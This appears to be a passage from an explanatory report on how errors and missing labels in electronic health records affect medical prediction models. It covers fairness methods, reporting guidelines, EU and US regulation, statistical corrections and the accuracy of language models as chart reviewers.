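Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, tested whether methods for making models fairer still work when group membership is uncertain. They tried six methods on datasets about reoffending, credit card defaults and politicians' Twitter posts. For the first two datasets, they assigned people to the wrong race or gender at controlled rates. For the third, they used three existing models that predict gender from posts with balanced accuracies of 72% to 77%.

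Their fairness score divides the lower group's rate of favorable predictions by the higher group's, so 1 means equal rates. The results for the Twitter data were as follows:

| Gender information used | Fairness score |
|---|---|
| No fairness method applied | 0.52 |
| Guessed gender, six methods | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| True gender, six methods | 0.84 to 0.94 |

The predictions of political party were about equally accurate in all three cases. Wang and Singh recommend using guessed groups only if the guesses are at least 75% accurate. In the two simulated datasets, it made little difference whether the errors fell mostly on one group or equally on both.

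The researchers used no medical data and treated the outcome labels as correct. Their score also rewards equal rates of favorable predictions across groups, which is the wrong goal when a disease is more common in one group. They calculated the scores with people's true race or gender, which a hospital with faulty records does not have. One of the six methods sets a separate cutoff for each guessed group to equalize the rates. A developer who checked its results with the same guesses would probably find nearly equal rates and miss the remaining gap between the true groups.

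### What reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for articles about prediction models, published by Collins, Moons and colleagues in 2024. Authors should explain how and when they assessed the outcome and whether they did so in the same way across social groups. They should also describe their data-quality checks, how much data was missing and how they handled it. An article can meet these requirements without estimating how many true cases its label misses.

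PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for appraising studies of medical AI models. Its questions cover the participants and data sources, the inputs, the outcome, and the analysis. One question is whether the researchers determined the outcome in a similar way for all participants.

The STANDING Together recommendations (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) cover datasets. There are 29, of which 18 are for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them. They include reporting who is missing from the data, how attributes such as ethnicity were recorded and which biases are known.

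Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022) checked 152 articles on machine-learning prediction models against the original TRIPOD reporting checklist, and the median article met only 38.7% of the applicable items.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act sets data quality requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data for training, validating and testing a system to suit its purpose and adequately reflect the people it is meant for. The data must also be "free of errors and complete" as far as possible. Recital 67, part of the Act's introductory text, applies this standard to "the labels" as well (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 67*).

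Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, identify gaps, and look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. Article 10 gives special attention to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, such as a model that helps decide whom clinicians test.

These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the start date to August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

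The amended Act lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. They also may not give other parties access to it, which could make it harder for independent auditors to compare results across groups.

Companies that follow the EU's official technical standards are presumed to comply with the duties those standards cover. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared by then. Developers therefore have no official standard for judging how free of errors a dataset must be.

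The legal route may change again under a reform of medical device law that the European Commission proposed in December 2025. The reform would move devices to a different section of the AI Act's list of regulated products. AI devices would still count as high-risk, but the core requirements might increasingly come through device law, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organizations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The full Parliament planned to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

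### Rules in the United States

American law does not generally require medical AI's training data to be free of errors. The FDA reviews many AI devices before sale, and in January 2025 it published draft guidance on what their makers should submit. The draft recommends that makers describe how the developers collected the data, how they established the true outcomes and how the model performs in different groups of patients. Such guidance is not binding. Taylor reported in October 2026 that guidance on AI was among the agency's priorities for the coming year.

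Some decision-support software is not legally a medical device, for example if it gives clinicians recommendations whose basis they can review for themselves. Separate rules cover decision support in EHR software that the federal government certifies. A rule that took effect for these products in January 2025 required vendors to let users see information about the predictive models they supplied, including how representative the training data were and how the developers had tested validity and fairness. It set no minimum level of data quality. In December 2025, ASTP/ONC, the office that runs the certification program, proposed removing these disclosure requirements.

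## Methods of correction and what they require

A developer may know that records miss cases without knowing how many they miss or in which patients. That information has to come from outside the records, and may be an error rate measured elsewhere or a sample of patients whose true values experts have checked. A developer with neither has to make an assumption about why the data are missing.

### Correcting a prevalence

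A developer who knows recording sensitivity (Se) and recording specificity (Sp) can solve the label-noise formula for the true prevalence. If p is the recorded prevalence,

$$\text{true prevalence} = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. In the earlier two-group example, the recorded figures were 19.6% in group A (sensitivity 0.9) and 13.6% in group B (sensitivity 0.6), with a specificity of 0.98 in both. The formula gives 0.176/0.88 for group A and 0.116/0.58 for group B, and both equal 20%.

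The answer depends heavily on the assumed sensitivity. For group B, it moves as follows:

| Assumed sensitivity in group B | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.2% |
| 0.6 (correct) | 20.0% |
| 0.7 | 17.1% |
| 0.8 | 14.9% |
| 0.9 | 13.2% |

A developer who borrowed group A's sensitivity for group B would get 13.2%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 13.6%.

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticize the estimator because it treats sensitivity and specificity as known, although studies only estimate them, and because it often gives a negative prevalence. The chart review of cognitive impairment in North Carolina estimated sensitivity at 60%, plus or minus 14 percentage points. With that uncertainty, group B's corrected prevalence could range from 16% to 26%.

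Corrected prevalence comes out negative mostly when a disease is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, sensitivity is 0.6 and specificity is 0.98, the recorded prevalence is 2.6%. A developer who assumes a specificity of 0.97 gets a corrected prevalence of −0.7%, and one who assumes 0.99 gets 2.7%. *Disease misclassification in electronic healthcare database studies* points out that estimating specificity this precisely takes a very large validation study. The paper derives formulas that correct the recorded prevalence using any two measures of accuracy. One formula avoids specificity by multiplying the recorded prevalence by the positive predictive value and dividing by the sensitivity. For group B, that gives 13.6% × 0.882 / 0.6, or 20%.

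The accuracy figures must also be unbiased for the data at hand, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* states. Dementia codes identified 36% of cases on the Pacific coast and 60% in the East South Central states. If 12% of people in both regions had dementia and specificity was 97% in both, correcting with the national sensitivity of 50% would give prevalence estimates of 8.4% and 14.6%. The correction would roughly double the recorded gap of about 3 percentage points between the regions.

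The same formula can correct a model's individual predictions, changing a prediction of 31% in group B back to 50%. This works only if the records include the same share of cases in every kind of patient within the group.

### Using a validation sample

A validation sample lets a developer estimate the errors in the model's own training data. Experts can rarely review the charts of everyone in a study (*Two-phase validation sampling via principal components to improve efficiency in multi-model estimation*, 2025), so they review the charts of some patients, and a statistical method extends their findings to the rest.

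#### Regression calibration

Regression calibration corrects a mismeasured input. In the earlier blood pressure example, the average pressure was 130 mmHg and single readings had an attenuation factor of 0.69. To use it, the developer needs a subset of patients with a much better measurement, such as the average of many readings on different days.

1. In the subset, regress the better measurement on the single reading and the model's other inputs.
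2. Use that equation to estimate the true pressure of every other patient. A reading of 160 becomes about 151.
3. Train the outcome model on these estimates. It now learns a slope of 0.04 per mmHg instead of 0.028.
4. Repeat the whole procedure on resampled data to see how much the slope varies, because the estimates in step 2 are themselves uncertain.

The correction does not change predictions at clinics that take single readings, because the steeper slope multiplies a smaller difference. It helps at clinics that measure differently. For the clinic that averages four readings, the developer keeps the slope and replaces only the equation from step 1. A reading of 160 there corresponds to a true pressure of 157, and the corrected model correctly predicts a risk of about 13%. The uncorrected model predicted 11%.

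The method assumes that, among patients with the same true pressure, the error is unrelated to the outcome. It also assumes that the equation holds for patients outside the subset, which nobody can check without measuring more of them.

#### Multiple imputation of the true value

Imputation can also correct labels. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) treats errors in health records as a missing-data problem, because every patient has a recorded value but only those in the validated subset have a known true value. Researchers choose whom to validate, so they know why the other true values are missing.

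1. Among validated patients, fit a model for the chance that a patient truly has the disease, given the recorded label, the inputs, the clinic and the group.
2. For every other patient, draw a true label at random according to that chance. In group B, a patient with no recorded diagnosis and a true risk of 50% is ill with a probability of 29%. For a true risk of 5%, the probability is 2%.
3. Train the prediction model on the completed data.
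4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 perhaps 20 times, varying the model from step 1 within its margin of error, and average the predictions.

The spread of results across the 20 rounds shows how much uncertainty the unknown labels add. The main weakness is the model in step 1. If it is wrong, for example because it omits a clinic whose doctors seldom code the disease, the corrected labels are biased too.

#### Noise-corrected training

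Noise-corrected training leaves the recorded labels alone and changes how the model learns from them.

1. For each patient, the model produces an estimate q of the true risk.
2. The training program converts q into the recorded risk it implies, (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × q, using the error rates for that patient's group.
3. It compares the implied risk with the recorded label and adjusts the model to reduce the mismatch.
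4. After training, the developer drops the conversion and uses q.

If records show the disease in 31% of one type of group B patient, the model learns a risk of q = 50% for that type. If sensitivity were 0.9 instead of 0.6, it would learn 33%. DCEM uses a similar conversion, with the estimated probability of being tested in place of sensitivity. Correcting during training cannot produce a risk below zero, unlike a correction applied afterward. It still assumes that error rates are the same for everyone in a group, and a small validation sample can rule out only large differences within the group.

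#### Who has to be in the sample

Correcting labels requires reviewing charts of patients without a recorded diagnosis. A developer who reviewed only group B's recorded cases would find that 88% are real, and might then lower the prevalence estimate from 13.6% to 12%, when the true prevalence is 20%. The sample also needs enough patients from every group, because otherwise the developer has to apply one group's sensitivity estimate to another.

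*Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (2026) sets out what correction requires when both an outcome and an input contain errors. Reviewers may check a patient's outcome, input, both or neither, and each of these four patterns must have been possible for every kind of patient. If the chance of review depended on patients' characteristics, the analysis must also weight each patient by the inverse of that chance.

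Reviewers who can check only some patients' records can favor the most informative patients. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025) describes a review of 100 of 1,000 patients in North Carolina. The researchers first divided patients by whether they had needed hospital or emergency care and whether their recorded allostatic load was high or low, then sampled from all four groups. They chose the last 48 patients because their outcomes differed most from what an uncorrected model predicted.

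### Correction without a validation sample

#### Inverse-probability weighting

Weighting uses only patients with an observed outcome and gives each a weight of 1 divided by the estimated probability that their outcome would be observed. Suppose clinicians test 80% of group A and 50% of group B, and 10% of each group has the disease. Each tested patient counts as 1.25 people in group A and 2 in group B. If clinicians choose whom to test at random within each group, the weighted prevalence is 10% in both.

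The untestable assumption is that tested and untested patients with the same recorded inputs have the same risk. Suppose instead that clinicians recognize who is likely to be ill, so that the 500 patients they test in group B include 90 of the 100 who are ill. The weighted prevalence is then 18%. Counting untested patients as healthy would have given 9%, much closer to the true 10%.

#### Joint models of health and visiting

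A joint model allows for a hidden factor U, such as frailty, that affects a patient's test results as well as how often the patient visits and gets tested. In a simplified form, the model of Yang and colleagues is

$$\text{visit rate} \propto e^{\gamma v + \sigma U}, \qquad P(\text{tested at a visit}) = \Phi(\alpha o + \delta U), \qquad \text{result} = \beta x + \theta U + \text{error},$$

where v, o and x are recorded characteristics and Φ converts any number into a probability. The pattern of visits and tests gives information about each patient's U, and the model uses it to adjust the estimate of β.

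In a simulation with a true effect of −0.5, the joint model's average error was 0.001. Ignoring both visits and testing gave an error of 0.19, and most methods that corrected only for visits were off by about 0.51, enough to hide the effect. But the joint model's error was 0.33 in another simulation, where patients' visits depended on their previous results, which the model does not allow for.

In the All of Us data, the joint model estimated that hemoglobin A1c was about 22% lower where neighborhood income was one standard deviation higher, compared with about 11% in models that ignored visits and testing. The larger figure may not be closer to the truth. If A1c averaged 6.0% in a typical area, it would imply averages of about 7.7% in areas one standard deviation poorer and 4.7% in areas one standard deviation richer, which is hard to believe. The method estimates associations, not individual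 risks, and it assumes that one normally distributed factor drives visits, tests and results, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

#### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation under different assumptions and gives the range of results. In the earlier lactate example, clinicians tested 300 of 1,000 patients and found 120 high values. The true share of patients with high lactate would be 12% if no untested patient had it and 82% if all of them did. A clinician might argue that untested patients are no more likely than tested ones to have high lactate, but at least a tenth as likely, which would narrow the range to between 15% and 40%.

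Weavil and colleagues tried best-case and worst-case versions of the allostatic load index, which together give a range of possible scores for each patient. A patient with six of the ten measurements recorded, two of them unhealthy, would score 0.2 if the four missing results were all counted as healthy and 0.6 if they were all counted as unhealthy.

A developer can also calculate how wrong an assumption would have to be to change a conclusion. For example, recorded prevalence might be 19.6% in group A and 13.6% in group B. If specificity is 0.98 in both groups and sensitivity is 0.9 in group A, true prevalence is equal when sensitivity in group B is 0.6, and higher in group B when its sensitivity is below 0.6. Someone who knows the local clinics can judge whether sensitivity that low is likely. If they set a plausible range for it, the range of results depends on the limits they choose,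 and the data cannot show whether the true value lies within those limits.

### The New York diabetes study

Diabetes and asthma had appeared far more closely linked in Conderino and colleagues' records of young adults in New York than in a national survey. The researchers tried several of these methods to correct for unequal testing and for the extra diagnoses that patients with frequent visits receive. They had no validation sample, so they compared their results with two surveys, one of which included blood tests.

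They first restricted the analysis to the 181,036 patients with enough data, meaning those whom a clinician had asked about hormone-related symptoms at least once, plus everyone the phenotype rule labeled diabetic. They then weighted these patients by the inverse of their estimated chance of having enough data, based on demographics, use of care and neighborhood. Separately, they analyzed the full sample, adjusting for each patient's number of encounters.

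| Source of the estimate | Odds ratio for diabetes, asthma against no asthma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Records, uncorrected | 3.01 | 2.86 to 3.18 |
| Records, missing-data methods | 1.79 | 1.67 to 1.92 |
| Records, adjusted for encounters | 1.42 | 1.34 to 1.51 |
| Telephone survey | 1.23 | 1.09 to 1.40 |
| Survey with blood tests | 1.38 | 1.01 to 1.91 |

The corrections also improved the estimates of ethnic differences in diabetes. The odds of diabetes were 1.93 times as high for Latino patients as for White patients in the uncorrected records, and 1.53 times as high in the telephone survey. Every corrected estimate was within 15% of the corresponding estimates from both surveys.

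Adjusting for the number of encounters brought the odds ratio closest to the survey results, but part of that reduction may be overcorrection. Asthma and diabetes both cause visits, so among people with the same number of visits, those without asthma are more likely to have another reason for them, such as diabetes, which lowers the odds ratio. Conderino and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite earlier research suggesting that it is small.

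A sample that gives a better odds ratio is not necessarily a better training set. The restricted sample kept every patient with recorded diabetes but only 38% of the others, so recorded prevalence rose from 3.1% to 7.8%. A model trained on it without further adjustment would predict risks that are far too high. Adding the number of encounters as an input would keep a model from giving asthma too much weight, but the model would still assign low risks to people who rarely see a doctor, because their labels would still be wrong.

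### Predicted outcomes in place of missing ones

When a test result is missing, a developer can predict it from the rest of the record. Prediction-based inference uses such predictions for everyone and corrects them with the results of those who had the test. For an average, the estimate is

$$\text{mean prediction (untested)} - \big[\text{mean prediction (tested)} - \text{mean result (tested)}\big].$$

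If a model's predictions of A1c average 5.8% among untested patients and are 0.2 points too low on average among tested patients, the corrected average for the untested patients is 6.0%. This is right if the predictions are equally far off in both groups. But if clinicians tested people because of warning signs missing from the model's data, the predictions may be too low only for the tested patients, in which case adding 0.2 points makes the estimate too high.

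Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes*, compared four of these methods with five older ones under ten patterns of missing outcomes. They measured how often each method found an association that did not exist, with a target rate of 5%. When outcomes were missing completely at random, the four prediction-based methods met this target and detected real associations more often than an analysis of tested patients alone. When missingness depended on recorded characteristics, only one of the four, which included inverse-probability weights, remained reliable. When missingness depended on the outcome itself, all four produced too many false positives in nearly every setting, including some where the analysis of tested patients did not.

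Replacing missing outcomes with predictions and treating them as observed performed worst. In the main simulations, this approach produced false associations essentially every time, even when outcomes were missing completely at random. A developer who trains on predicted diagnoses as if they were real makes the same mistake.

In real records, whether a value is missing probably depends on the outcome. In the All of Us data, 32.0% of participants with an A1c result had diabetes, compared with 19.8% of the whole sample that Chen and colleagues analyzed for that test. The prediction-based methods narrowed the margins of error in this sample, but the missing results are unknown, so the comparison cannot show whether the estimates were more accurate.

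### Language models as chart reviewers

Free-text notes contain many facts that codes omit, and a language model can process the notes in seconds. Its accuracy depends on the question and how much of the record it has to process.

Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested 12 models on notes from 100 patients, one note per patient, at a clinic for interstitial lung disease, which inflames or scars the lungs. Seven of the models answered ten yes-or-no questions about as accurately as three lung physicians, who averaged 96.2%. The standard was the physicians' own consensus, which favored the physicians. The two models tested on naming the type of disease were right 91.1% and 88.0% of the time. Asking all ten questions ten times cost between $0.05 and $10.50 per note, so asking them once would cost a tenth of that.

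Whole records are harder for language models to interpret. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questions for a national heart registry from the unprocessed records of 25 patients. The models' answers exactly matched the reviewers' consensus on 87% of questions, while two human reviewers agreed with each other on about 98%. Accuracy averaged 96% for questions about medications and events but 62% for questions about when something happened. The models declined to answer only 1% of the time, although they had instructions to decline when unsure. Newer models may do better, but date errors are a particular concern for labels of new disease, which depend on when a condition began.

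When a model's output differs from the reference data, the reference data may be wrong. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model matched about 84% of the routine data from cancer notes, but a manual review found that about 7.5% of those data were inconsistent with the notes. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025) reports a few diagnoses that the model found but human annotators had missed. Physicians also disagree. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, Cohen's kappa for agreement on patients' symptoms was 0.69 between the model and a physician and 0.73 between two physicians.

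#### Confirming diagnoses

In *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models*, Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2026) studied 309 cancer patients with a code for the disease, which some cancer drugs can cause. Two lung specialists determined which patients had it. One model, given both notes and insurance claims, flagged 24.3% of the patients, all of whom had the disease. The researchers then calculated what a drug-safety study would find if a drug tripled the odds of the disease. The study would find an odds ratio of 2.67 using the model's labels and 1.07 using a leading rule based on claims. It would need 591 patients with the model and 27,200 with the rule.

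Everyone in the study already had a code, so the results provide no information about patients whose disease was never coded. Removing false cases helps a drug-safety study a great deal, but it does not help a screening model find patients whose disease is missing from the records.

#### Recovering missing values

Lotspeich, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to enhance clinically-driven missing data recovery algorithms*, used a language model without showing it any patient data. The 100 patients in the North Carolina chart review were missing 413 of the 1,000 measurements in their allostatic load index. Reviewers recovered 45 of these by searching the charts for related diagnoses, such as diabetes when an A1c result was missing, which took 100 hours over six months. The researchers then asked the model for more diagnoses to search for, had clinicians vet the suggestions,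 and ran the search automatically. This search recovered 73 values for the same patients, and 789 of 4,009 missing values across all 1,000 patients.

Of those 789 values, 581 were for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Reviewers and the automatic search disagreed most about this measurement, because a code for an infection can mean anything from sepsis to a cold. Because the search looks for diagnoses, it can recover only unhealthy values. It raised the median index from 0.33 to 0.40, and people with more recorded diagnoses had more chances of a higher score.

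#### What notes cannot contain

Neither human reviewers nor language models can find in a note what nobody asked about or observed. The 52-year-old woman with undiagnosed diabetes has a note about her knee that does not mention her blood sugar. Language models can recover facts that clinicians wrote down but did not code, so they help most where notes are thorough. If the clinics with thorough notes mostly serve richer patients, better extraction could widen the gap in recording sensitivity between richer and poorer patients.

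Language models are better suited to extending expert review than to replacing it. A model can label every chart, and experts can check a random sample that includes apparent non-cases. The developer can then apply the corrections described above using the model's sensitivity and specificity in that sample.

### Changing what gets collected

The alternative is to collect the missing data, for example by testing patients according to a protocol instead of only when a clinician suspects disease. If a clinic gives every patient over 35 an A1c test, its diabetes label means the same thing for all of them. Weavil and colleagues contrast health records with the MacArthur study of aging, an early source of the allostatic load index, where researchers could make sure that participants had all ten measurements.

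Testing a random sample is cheaper and can settle questions that existing data cannot, however much there is. In the lactate example, the records were equally consistent with 280 of the 700 untested patients having high lactate and with only 30 having it. Testing 100 of the 700, chosen at random, would find about 40 high values in the first case and about 4 in the second. The developer would not need to know why clinicians had left those patients untested.

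The same approach works for questionnaires. In the earlier example, 540 of 1,000 surgical patients answered, and 78% of them had improved, although the true figure was 70%. Suppose staff phone 100 of the 460 non-responders, chosen at random, and reach them all. About 61 will have improved. Each patient reached represents 4.6 non-responders, so the estimate for all 1,000 is (420 + 61 × 4.6)/1,000, or 70%. Some patients will not pick up the phone. If staff reached only 80 of the 100, outcomes would remain uncertain for 20% of the non-responders instead of all of them. In the joint replacement trial, calls raised the response rate from 32% to 82%.

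These examples support the view that improving the data helps more than improving the algorithm. Weighting, joint models and prediction-based inference all use assumptions in place of missing facts, and when the assumptions fail, the corrected answer can be worse than the uncorrected one. Measuring those facts in a modest random sample removes the need for such assumptions. The sample can also be used for every later model that uses the same data, whereas a statistical correction usually has to be worked out again for each one.

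Collecting validation data is slow and expensive. Conderino and colleagues defend their methods as imperfect but feasible where nobody can pay for a validation sample. New tests also cannot show what a patient's blood sugar was in 2017, and a sample goes out of date when clinical practice changes. Collection also burdens patients with blood draws, repeated phone calls and false alarms that lead to further tests. Those who are hardest to reach may refuse most often, which would bring back some of the original bias.

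Developers have a strong reason to collect a random sample when a measurement is cheap and safe, and even 100 patients can show whether a correction is roughly right. This is not an option for risky procedures such as cardiac catheterization, which no hospital would perform on randomly chosen healthy people to complete a training set. A developer predicting acute coronary syndrome therefore has to use a weaker outcome for patients who did not have the procedure, such as heart attacks in the following month, and report how much the results depend on it.
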